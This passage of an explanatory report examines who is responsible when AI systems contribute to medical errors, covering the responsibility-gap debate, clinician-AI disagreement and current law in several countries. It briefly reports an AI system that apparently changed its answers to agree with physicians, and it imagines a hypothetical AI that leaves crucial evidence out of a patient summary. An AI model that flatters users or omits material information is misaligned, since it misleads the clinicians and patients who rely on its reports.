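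In November 2020, the District Court ruled for the laboratory without a trial. It found no evidence that Livingston had received the report, so the report's wording could not have affected his treatment. The court also held that no reasonable jury could find the classification wrong, or find that any mistake in it was merely administrative. Williams had also argued that Athena broke federal rules that require laboratories to issue corrected reports promptly when they detect an error. The court held that only regulators, not patients, can enforce those rules.

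In March 2021, the District Court ordered Williams to pay the companies $42,512 in legal fees and her lawyers to pay $63,768, after complaints about how her side had handled evidence. Another person had to pay $30,000. No appeal seems to have changed the outcome.

The court never decided whether any of the doctors had been negligent in losing track of the result, because they were not defendants. The failure to pass on the report may have mattered even though it listed the variant as being of "unknown significance", because Livingston already suspected Dravet syndrome and might have taken up the offer to test the parents. The court noted that Athena would not have reclassified the variant before the boy died even if Livingston had asked, but it did not discuss what the parents' results might have changed.

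Livingston's records, which the counsellor obtained in 2014, mentioned that someone had ordered an SCN1A test. If that entry dates from 2007, anyone checking the file for outstanding results could have seen that this one was missing. The judgment does not mention anyone whose job was to check.

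## Whether AI leaves a gap in responsibility

Amy Williams's lawyers could at least question the doctors and laboratory staff who had dealt with her son's test. Suppose instead that an AI system drafts the BRCA2 patient's integrated diagnosis and leaves out the counsellor's letter, although it has the letter, and nobody can work out why. The oncologist approves "likely pathogenic", and the patient takes olaparib and becomes severely anaemic. Someone seems to owe her an answer, but it is not obvious who. If nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm, there is a responsibility gap.

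### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as its manual describes is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual rules out. This is fair because the manual tells the operator what the machine will do. A machine that learns from data upsets this arrangement because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a given case.

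One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images where no senior pathologist is available. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. He thinks it would be unjust to hold them responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew about this limitation beforehand.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He considers blaming the programmers, the commanding officer and the weapon itself, and rejects all three. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility. He argues that someone must be answerable for deaths in war, and concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

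Applied to medicine, the argument is:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen the result.
2. Clinicians lack this control and foresight over a system that learned its behaviour from data.
3. The system's developers lack them too.
4. The system itself cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

The machines Matthias and Sparrow had in mind differ from those a tumour board would use. Matthias's hardest cases are machines that keep learning while in use, whereas a hospital can usually test a fixed version of an LLM before adopting it. But a fixed version can still be unpredictable, as GPT-4o was when researchers gave it the same cancer cases several times.

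Sparrow describes a weapon that attacks for its own reasons, which makes it far more autonomous than anything a tumour board uses. He also describes a more relevant case, a fighter pilot who decides whether to fire but relies on software to tell friends from enemies. An oncologist who decides on treatment from an AI summary is in much the same position.

### Choosing to rely on a tool

The first premise is too demanding if "control" means predicting every output. An oncologist who prescribes olaparib can't predict which patients will become anaemic, but he is still responsible for judging that the benefits justify the risk and for ordering blood tests. Similarly, he can know that an AI system sometimes leaves things out, even though he can't predict which letter it will omit.

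Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, where an officer who orders fire takes the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer's orders no longer determine whom the weapons attack. Systems that prepare cases for a tumour board seem closer to artillery, since people choose the patient and the question, and errors are a known risk.

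The oncologist is then responsible for his choice to rely on the system, which could be reasonable even if it turns out badly. The choice is easier to defend if he knew how often the system omits important evidence and had some way to check. If the developer published no such figures, he had little basis for the choice. If the hospital required him to use the system, the choice was mostly the hospital's.

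Another reply is that someone could accept responsibility in advance. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes giving a person a prestigious office in return for agreeing to answer for what an unpredictable machine does. A hospital could make this part of its medical director's job, and the anaemic woman would then know whom to ask. The director would be accountable, but agreeing to answer for a harm doesn't make someone morally to blame for it. The exchange would also be a bad deal for a junior doctor, who would get neither the prestige nor the power to withdraw the system.

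Even with these replies, nobody will be to blame for some harms, because everyone chose carefully and a rare error still got through. Such harms also occur in medicine without AI. Matthias himself accepts that nobody is responsible when a remote-controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the loss. Sparrow likewise tolerates the occasional accident in war, but not a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills. By the same test, one unexplained omission in a thousand cases may be an accident, but a hospital has a serious gap in responsibility if omissions keep harming patients and nobody can explain or prevent them.

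### What developers and hospitals control

Developers can't foresee each output, but they have a lot of control over how often a system goes wrong. For example, Microsoft's history agent missed fewer important facts with better instructions, and TumorBoard's safety governor reduced the rate of harmful recommendations.

Matthias anticipates this reply and says that a statistic about how well a machine usually works doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't answer the question of responsibility. He is right that an error rate can't explain why the system failed this particular woman. But developers can be responsible for the rate itself. The team behind the lung cancer program chose to accept more false alarms, and patients can reasonably ask them to justify that choice, even if they have a good justification.

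The argument also depends on the unstated premise that only clinicians, developers and the system could be responsible. Schulzke, replying to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command solves the problem by distributing responsibility among many people. A hospital has a similar hierarchy. Someone bought the AI system, someone told it that letters to families rarely matter, and someone decided that the board would spend two minutes on each patient. They did not need to predict any of the system's outputs to see that these decisions could cause harm.

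If the hospital knew that its summaries sometimes left out letters but didn't give reviewers a list of omitted documents, the woman's anaemia would be the result of a badly designed service, and the people who designed it should answer for it. They could be hard to identify, because this is the problem of many hands again and software suppliers are now involved too.

Research on AI ethics may not have focused enough on hospitals. Martinho, Sobreiro and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, reviewed 187 papers and reported significant gaps in organisational responsibility. But they selected the papers by scoring keywords in titles and abstracts, so they may have missed work that uses different terms.

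The second and third premises are therefore true of individual outputs but not of the decisions to build, buy and rely on the system. The remaining gap is much smaller than the argument implies, and mostly concerns blame for errors that nobody could reasonably have prevented.

### Could an AI system be accountable?

The gap would also close if the AI system itself could be held accountable. It would have to explain its conclusion, face sanctions if it reached that conclusion improperly, and make amends to the patient. Current systems can do some of this.

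Explaining a diagnosis means giving the actual reasons for it and responding to objections. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) argues that diagnostic AI can't do this because it finds correlations in data, and any "reasons" come from the clinician who interprets its output. The paper was written before doctors could argue with an LLM, which can now defend a diagnosis, cite documents and revise its answer when the oncologist mentions the counsellor's letter. But the LLM's explanation may not describe what produced the answer. The LLM may also revise its answer just to agree with the oncologist, as the AI system in the trial by Everett and colleagues seems to have done when it saw physicians' diagnoses.

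It is harder still to sanction an AI system. Sparrow considers docking a machine's wages, restricting its freedom or destroying it, but argues that none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. A hospital should switch off or retrain a dangerous AI system, but this would be no more a punishment than withdrawing a faulty infusion pump.

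Making amends involves acknowledging the wrong, repairing the damage and paying compensation. An AI system has no money of its own, and it loses nothing by apologising. But it could do some of the repair better than people. For example, it could search the records of every hospital that used the same software, find other patients whose family letters were missing from their summaries, and draft corrected reports. People would still have to authorise and pay for the search.

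*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) goes further and argues that AI systems can't be morally responsible at all, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. Whether any AI system could be conscious is disputed, but this report may not need to settle that.

The strongest argument on the other side compares AI systems to companies. A company isn't conscious and can't suffer, but courts fine companies and regulators demand explanations from them. If the purpose of accountability is to compensate victims and prevent further harm, the law could require an AI system to have an insurance fund, keep full records and shut down after a certain number of errors. Some writers also defend punishing machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* responds to the objection that an autonomous weapon would leave nobody to punish.

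The comparison with companies shows that some sanctions don't require suffering. But fines change a company's behaviour because they affect its owners and managers, who can run it differently. A fine paid from an AI system's fund would affect whoever paid into the fund, and developers would have to make the changes. The scheme might compensate patients well, but it would work by holding people accountable. It could also give developers an excuse to blame the software. Sparrow points out that people would owe moral concern to a machine that could suffer punishment. A hospital would then have to consider the machine's interests before switching it off.

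### Blame on the nearest person

If an AI system contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the blame may fall on the oncologist whose name is on the form. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians similarly risk becoming "liability sinks", held legally liable for an AI system's advice without having had much influence over how it reached that advice.

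Sparrow also worries that if the commanding officer is always held responsible for an autonomous weapon, the officer might be punished for acts he couldn't control. A rule that a clinician must sign every AI diagnosis has the same weakness, because it ensures that someone can always be held responsible, whether or not that person could have prevented the harm.

In the BRCA2 case, an investigator would find the oncologist's approval within minutes. Finding the instruction that made the system ignore letters to families could take months, especially if the supplier considers its prompts confidential. An investigator who stopped at the approval would blame the oncologist and leave the instruction in place for the next patient.

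Matthias also dismisses human sign-off, and he is right that a signature means little when the reviewer lacks the time or expertise to check the diagnosis. But he goes too far in saying that nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. Checking can be quicker than doing the work, as it was for the physicians who oversaw AMIE.

Clinicians who relied on AI can still be at fault. An oncologist who had the counsellor's letter, 20 minutes to read it and the power to reject the draft is responsible for not reading it. But an oncologist who had only two minutes and had never heard of the letter is in the crumple zone, blamed for an error they had little chance of catching. A fair investigation would establish what the clinician could have known and changed in their actual working conditions, and who set those conditions.

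### Meaningful human control

If a signature doesn't guarantee control, something else has to guarantee it. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. They call these conditions tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The BRCA2 patient's clinicians care whether the variant is harmful, so evidence from her family should change the system's conclusion. A system that ignores the counsellor's letter fails this condition, even if a doctor approves everything it writes.

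Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A clinical safety lead who has studied the system's errors and knows that she answers for its use might meet this condition, but an oncologist who approves drafts without knowing that the system leaves out letters doesn't.

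On this account, a human doesn't have to approve each decision. A narrow system that reads eye scans on its own could meet both conditions if it responds to the right evidence and someone competent answers for it. A tumour board that approves AI drafts without reading them could fail both. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, note that on this account clinicians should override a system when its output fails to reflect the reasons that matter to the people affected, not whenever they disagree with it.

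The conditions are hard to test. Clinicians, patients and health services may have different reasons, for instance when deciding whether a 50% chance of benefit justifies an expensive drug, and tracking doesn't determine whose reasons should count most. Tracing could also lead to someone who fully understands the system but can't change it. To avoid creating another crumple zone, a hospital should give that person the power to stop the system's use.

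### When the clinician and the AI system disagree

Suppose the oncologist thinks the BRCA2 variant is probably harmless, but an AI system that is usually more accurate than he is classifies it as likely pathogenic. If the disagreement were with a colleague, the two could compare reasons. Kempt and Nagel treat doctors as epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well placed to judge, so each should become less confident when another disagrees.

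They argue that an AI system shifts the burden of proof to the physician, who must either adopt a diagnosis he can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain fully why it is wrong. The system's good record across cases in general doesn't resolve a disagreement about one patient. They compare the system to a trusted colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before explaining it. The physician shouldn't just adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

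An invented calculation shows how much a good record is worth. Suppose the question is whether a variant is harmful, the AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, the physician is right in 80, and their errors are unrelated:

both right = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 cases in 100

only the AI system right = 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 cases

only the physician right = 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 cases

both wrong = 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 cases

The physician and the AI system disagree in 26 cases, and the system is right in 18 of those, or 69%. If the physician knows nothing else, he is more likely to be right if he follows the system. But following it would be a mistake in almost a third of disagreements, so he can't justify doing so just by citing the 90%. If he has read the counsellor's letter and the system hasn't, the 69% no longer applies, because he has evidence that the system lacked.

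Each choice commits him to a different justification.

| Choice | What the physician has to justify |
|---|---|
| Follow the AI system | Why its record applies to this patient, and why his own evidence matters less |
| Keep his own diagnosis | What the system missed or misjudged, or why it is unreliable in this kind of case |
| Ask a colleague | Why the patient can safely wait, and why this colleague can judge the point in dispute |
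| Get more evidence first | Which result could settle the question, and why it is worth the delay |

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician can go ahead if the AI system agrees but must get a second opinion from another physician if it disagrees. In the example, the AI system and the physician agree in 74 of every 100 cases, so only 26 need a second opinion. If the second physician is as accurate as the first and their errors are unrelated, the second physician would choose the right answer in about 21 of those 26 cases, compared with 18 if the first physician always followed the AI system.

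The rule doesn't catch errors when the physician and the AI system agree on a wrong diagnosis. The example has only two such cases, but real errors are rarely independent, since doctors and AI systems tend to find the same cases hard. If both lack the counsellor's letter, they will probably agree, and the rule will miss the error. In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand reply to Kempt and Nagel that the burden of proof is symmetrical. This seems right, at least in the sense that a physician should be able to justify a diagnosis whether or not the AI system agrees with it.

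Physicians could also get around the rule by looking at the AI's diagnosis first and fitting their own to it. Kempt and Nagel acknowledge this in a blog post, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021). They suggest having the system respond only after the physician has committed to a diagnosis, and otherwise relying on physicians' ethics. The first suggestion is more dependable.

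Pozzi and colleagues doubt that any single rule can settle disagreements between a doctor and an AI system. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung and a history of stomach or bowel bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners because similar patients did best on it. The doctor prefers close monitoring, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding again. Always following the system would give too little weight to what the patient said, while always overruling it would ignore what it had learned from other patients. Asking a second doctor takes time the patient may not have, and that doctor might suggest a third treatment.

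In their example, the disagreement could lead the doctor to a short course of blood thinners, a compromise neither side first proposed. Compromise works for treatment, which often has intermediate options. It works less well for diagnosis, because the woman's variant either causes disease or doesn't, and "uncertain" describes the evidence. Even so, a disagreement could prompt someone to look for the missing letter.

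*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that, under English negligence law, better average results alone can't create a duty for a hospital to adopt an AI system.

### What clinicians say about responsibility

Clinicians seem to accept responsibility for AI-assisted decisions, but many don't want to bear it alone. *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025) reports interviews with 40 clinicians, administrators and AI developers at one NHS trust in the West Midlands. Of these, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share accountability, so at least 11 held both views. The two views are compatible if others can be accountable alongside the person with primary responsibility.

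One doctor who signs treatment orders wondered how much of the blame for wrong AI advice would fall on the developers. Another expected patients to blame the doctor, not the system, if the AI recommended unnecessary invasive tests. A developer asked whether a system giving a patient the wrong priority would count as a user error or an algorithmic fault, and wanted an agreed procedure for reporting such incidents.

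The study can't show how common these views are among clinicians. It gives its sample as 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators in one place and as 20, ten and ten in another. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part, and junior staff may have held back in focus groups with senior colleagues.

Yousefi Dahka and Koivumäki (2026) interviewed four health professionals and five AI experts in Finland for *Bridging perspectives*. Both groups recognised the importance of responsibility when introducing AI, but nine people are too few to show whether the groups would divide responsibility in the same way.

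Clinicians also differ on what kind of colleague an AI system resembles, which affects how obliged they would feel to justify overruling it. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on melanoma detection, some compared the AI's second opinion to that of a more expert colleague, and others to that of a peer or someone less expert. Several used it only when they were unsure, so they might never learn that it disagreed with a diagnosis they felt confident about.

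*Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that patients tended to expect AI to make diagnosis more accurate and efficient, but were more often hesitant than willing to have it used in their own care. Both patients and physicians judged AI partly by how it would affect trust and responsibility.

These studies record what people think should happen. There is much less evidence about whom hospitals actually hold accountable. Strong and colleagues found that studies of clinicians working with AI often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. Nouis and colleagues reported that NHS clinicians were concerned that the AI systems' audit logs were not part of the trust's process for investigating serious incidents. An investigator there could see who had signed a decision but might not see the AI output that person had received.

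## Who answers under current law

No single law settles whose duty it was to catch an error, and an investigator would have to work that out even with a complete log of the AI system's output. Licensing and data protection laws limit who may decide, device regulators control which software may be sold, and courts decide who pays for harm. All three areas of law were still changing in October 2026, and one of the biggest changes for patients in the EU is due on 9 December.

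### May an AI system make the decision?

Article 17 of Japan's Medical Practitioners' Act allows only physicians to practise medicine. The health ministry (2018) applied this rule to AI in a notice to prefectural health departments. A physician who uses an AI program is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final judgement.

The notice relies on a study led by Kazuaki Yokoyama, a blood cancer specialist at the University of Tokyo. His group described AI as a support tool that presents information more efficiently at particular steps in the physician's reasoning. They wrote that the physician decides "at least for the time being", and that physicians should bear the responsibility provided they get proper training in AI. The ministry's instruction contains neither qualification, so a Japanese physician is responsible even without that training.

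Japan has since passed a general AI law, but the guidelines under it rely on voluntary effort, according to a ministry notice to hospitals (2026). The trade journal INNERVISION (2026) reports that software that treats patients, such as programs for insomnia or quitting smoking, still works under a physician's diagnosis and guidance.

France is known for its "human guarantee", the principle that people keep control of medical AI, which Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Quelle responsabilité pour le médecin* traces to Article 17 of the country's 2021 bioethics law. The Assemblée nationale's final text of the article requires clinicians to tell patients when they use a device that learned from large amounts of data, gives those clinicians access to the data and results, and makes designers ensure that users can understand how the device works. It doesn't require a human to decide. An earlier amendment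 had aimed to guarantee that a health professional validated the results, but the final text leaves this out.

The French ban on automated care decisions comes from other laws. Renner, Valois and colleagues explain it in *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (2026), a draft guide by France's health authority, the HAS, and its data regulator, the CNIL. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits making decisions that significantly affect a person without meaningful human involvement, unless the person explicitly consents or a law specifically authorises it. According to the guide, no French or EU law authorises automated decisions in care, and consent is generally a poor basis for them. French doctors also may not give up their professional independence.

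Citing a ruling by the EU's highest court on bank credit scores, Renner and colleagues say that a human must do more than validate the AI system's output. A tumour board that approves every AI draft unread could therefore be making unlawful automated decisions, even if its rules allow the AI system only to make recommendations. According to the draft guide, it is also unlawful for software to clear patients in a screening programme if no professional reviews the negative results. AP-HP's *Guide HAS/CNIL* (2026) gives 16 April 2026 as the end of the public consultation on the draft.

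In the US, states license health professionals, and an AI system can't hold a medical licence. Some states have added rules about AI. Texas lets practitioners use AI in diagnosis if they act within their licence, review the records it creates and tell the patient they are using it. California prohibits health insurers from using AI alone to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and a licensed professional must make that decision. Illinois bars AI systems from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Of these three laws, only the Texas law deals directly with a diagnosis like the BRCA2 patient's.

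Utah has made an exception through an agreement, announced in January 2026, that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to relax particular rules for companies that test AI under agreed conditions. The trial covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone, and Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system.

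This trial is "AI decides alone" on the scale of five arrangements, but for a narrow task. A clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug, and the system decides whether anything has changed enough to stop a renewal. The trial shows that a state can authorise an AI system to make a medical decision and can arrange beforehand for someone to pay for mistakes.

### When the software is a regulated device

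An AI system that is only allowed to advise can still need a regulator's permission. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these criteria.

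| To escape device regulation, the software must | What this means for the BRCA2 patient |
|---|---|
| Not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as genetic sequences | It may read the radiologist's report but not the scan |
| Work from medical information, such as reports, test results and guidelines | It may use her diagnosis, her treatment history and olaparib's official labelling |
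| Support a health professional's judgement and not replace or direct it | It may list treatments for her oncologist to consider |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations | It must show the oncologist which evidence it used and how |

The first criterion brings much of precision medicine under regulation. The FDA treats a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern, so software that reads the file and recommends approved drugs is a device. But software can be exempt if a clinician enters the result of an FDA-authorised test for EGFR, a gene that matters in lung cancer, and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. The two programs might recommend the same drug, but the second uses a result that an authorised test has already produced from the raw data.

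An orchestrator might use one agent to summarise letters and another to read scans. The FDA assesses each function of such a product separately, so it could regulate the scan reader as a device and leave the summariser unregulated.

The FDA distinguishes a list of options from a specific directive, so the third criterion seems to rule out software that gives a single answer. However, the agency says it won't enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that uses symptoms and laboratory values to suggest a single diagnosis when the alternatives are very unlikely. The clinician must still review and finalise the diagnosis.

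Clinicians need more than a list of citations to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used, and how the algorithm performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data and show the clinician how its logic applied to that person.

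The guidance describes a program that fails this test. The program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The clinician has enough time and training to use it, but can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore treats it as a device. A good summary of overall performance doesn't help if the clinician can't check the advice for the individual patient.

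The FDA also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information". A system that had the counsellor's letter and left it out would plainly fail to meet this expectation. But the oncologist couldn't detect the omission from a summary that looked complete, so the advice to flag missing data matters. An LLM might also fail because its explanations can be unreliable.

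Under the FDA's guidance, software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians won't have time to review it. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the previous version put this limit under the third criterion and that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical". The examples are mostly emergencies such as strokes. A breast cancer board with two minutes per patient isn't dealing with an emergency, but it may have as little time to review the evidence as a doctor who is.

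The FDA issued the new version on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger call this unusual for changes of this size. On 29 January, the FDA replaced the new version with one containing minor corrections. The agency's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation. The changes also make the reviewing clinician more important, because software can avoid FDA review on the assumption that a clinician will check it instead.

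EU device law has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a clinician can review. The test is whether the software has a medical purpose. The French regulator ANSM gives the example of a program that calculates a patient's insulin dose from past glucose readings. It can be a device because it generates new information about that patient to guide treatment. A program that drafts a diagnosis for the BRCA2 patient would probably be a device for the same reason, while one that only stored her reports would probably not be.

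AI devices fall into risk classes IIa to III under the EU's device regulation, according to *Logiciels et intelligence artificielle (IA) en santé* (2021), by the French industry association Snitem. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in these classes before they get the CE mark that allows their sale. Hospitals may build their own devices without a CE mark only under strict conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. Renner and colleagues warn that such a hospital takes on a supplier's duties as well as a user's. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose LLM to draft diagnoses could take on both sets of duties without realising it.

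In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. It set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### The oversight that EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI medical devices that need a notified body's assessment (Snitem, 2025), so most AI systems that propose a diagnosis will count as high-risk.

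Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An oncologist who didn't know that the system omits letters could not oversee it in the way Article 14 requires.

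The Act doesn't say how long a review should take or require a human to approve every output. Renner and colleagues list basic open questions, such as which specialty the reviewer should belong to, when the review should happen and whether the reviewer should be involved in the patient's care. They recommend that a professional review every AI result that could have a large effect on care. For non-clinical uses, reviewers could check a selection of results.

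They also recommend that hospitals have a procedure for cases where a clinician explicitly disagrees with an AI system. The clinician would record the decision and the medical or human reasons for it, and the hospital would look for patterns across these cases. Within months, it could discover that a system kept ignoring family letters. Someone who wasn't at a consultation, such as a medical secretary, shouldn't approve an AI-written note of it, because they couldn't recognise an invented statement.

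The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That period may be too short for precision medicine. Amy Williams learned of her son's genetic result seven years after the laboratory reported it, and a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply in August 2027, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, including medical devices. The date could matter less if the EU adopts the European Commission's December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its high-risk duties would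 not apply directly.

Until then, European hospitals still have duties under device law and the GDPR. French hospitals must also tell patients about AI in their care, and the HAS (2026) advises patients that professionals must tell them when using AI.

### Claims against clinicians

No country covered here has special liability rules for clinicians who use AI. Renner and colleagues write that in France the professional remains "entirely responsible" under ordinary law and answers both for using the AI system and for how much autonomy they allowed it. French doctors still aren't liable for every software error, because a patient who sues a doctor there usually has to prove fault, as in Britain and the US.

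The BRCA2 patient would have to show that a reasonable oncologist would not have relied on the AI draft. If her oncologist had the counsellor's letter in his own inbox and ignored it, she has a good case. If the letter was available only to the software, and the hospital had told him the software's summaries were complete, her case against him is weak.

The General Medical Council tells British doctors that they remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The US Federation of State Medical Boards advised in 2024 that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Both bodies deal with professional conduct and cannot decide who pays compensation.

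In 2025, University of York researchers working with the foundation of the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, advised that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations until Britain reforms its product liability law. Under this approach, a tool could show the oncologist the counsellor's letter but could not recommend that he prescribe olaparib.

American juries decide many malpractice cases, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor's treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably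 for accepting it. When it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the doctor.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient if the AI system had found the bleed, compared with 50.0% if the AI system had also missed it. The figures for the cancer case were 78.7% and 63.5%. Participants also tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI system made mistakes.

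The radiologist made the same error in each version, so the AI's output changed how participants judged the radiologist. That is partly reasonable, because a doctor who ignores a correct warning passes up a chance to prevent harm. But the participants knew the outcome of the case. A radiologist who dismisses twenty flags a day, nearly all of them false alarms, doesn't know which one will later become evidence in a lawsuit.

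These experiments don't predict verdicts, because participants read short written cases and didn't sit through a trial, hear opposing experts at length or deliberate as a jury. Still, a doctor who read them could reasonably conclude that following an AI system's advice is legally safer, especially when it recommends standard care. Fear of liability would then add to automation bias. Recording the reasons for rejecting advice should help, as should evidence of the system's false alarm rate.

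No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a clinician was negligent for following or rejecting a diagnosis from a modern AI system, so *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care AI Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) draws mostly on disputes about older software. In one of these, *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a patient suffered brain damage after surgery, and her family blamed the design of the software that the hospital used to order monitoring. A US appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue. The software wasn't AI, but the case shows that a clinician's involvement doesn't automatically end a claim against the developer.

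### Claims against hospitals

A patient often has a better claim against the hospital than against any individual. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also have been negligent itself in how it chose or ran the software. If it knew that summaries sometimes left out letters and did nothing, the BRCA2 patient could sue it for failing to act without proving that the oncologist did anything wrong.

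In England, an NHS trust normally pays compensation through a state-backed indemnity scheme, so an oncologist it employs is unlikely to pay personally. Doctors in private practice need their own cover. US doctors are often independent of the hospital where they work, which makes it harder for patients to hold the hospital liable for a doctor's mistake.

Contracts can also shift the cost. A supplier might agree to reimburse the hospital for claims its software causes, or insist that the hospital reimburse the supplier. Such clauses usually don't limit what the patient can claim, but they affect who has a financial reason to fix the problem. A hospital that has promised to cover all the supplier's losses has lost much of its ability to press the supplier for a fix.

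A patient who sues a hospital must still prove negligence, and the evidence is likely to be in the hospital's or the supplier's computers. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make this easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a patient proved a breach of a relevant duty, courts could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own rules therefore still govern negligence claims over AI.

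### Claims against the manufacturer

In a product liability claim, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), she has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

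The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles an old argument. It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. It applies to products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification can make an old product count as a new one.

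Suppose a company launches a summary system in 2027, and the BRCA2 patient's hospital in the EU buys it. The system omits the counsellor's letter, and she develops severe anaemia on olaparib. Her first problem is that she can't see the instructions that made it ignore family letters. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets, but the company can't refuse just because its prompts are confidential.

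A court must presume that the system is defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The patient shows that the system breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
- An obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use caused the harm.

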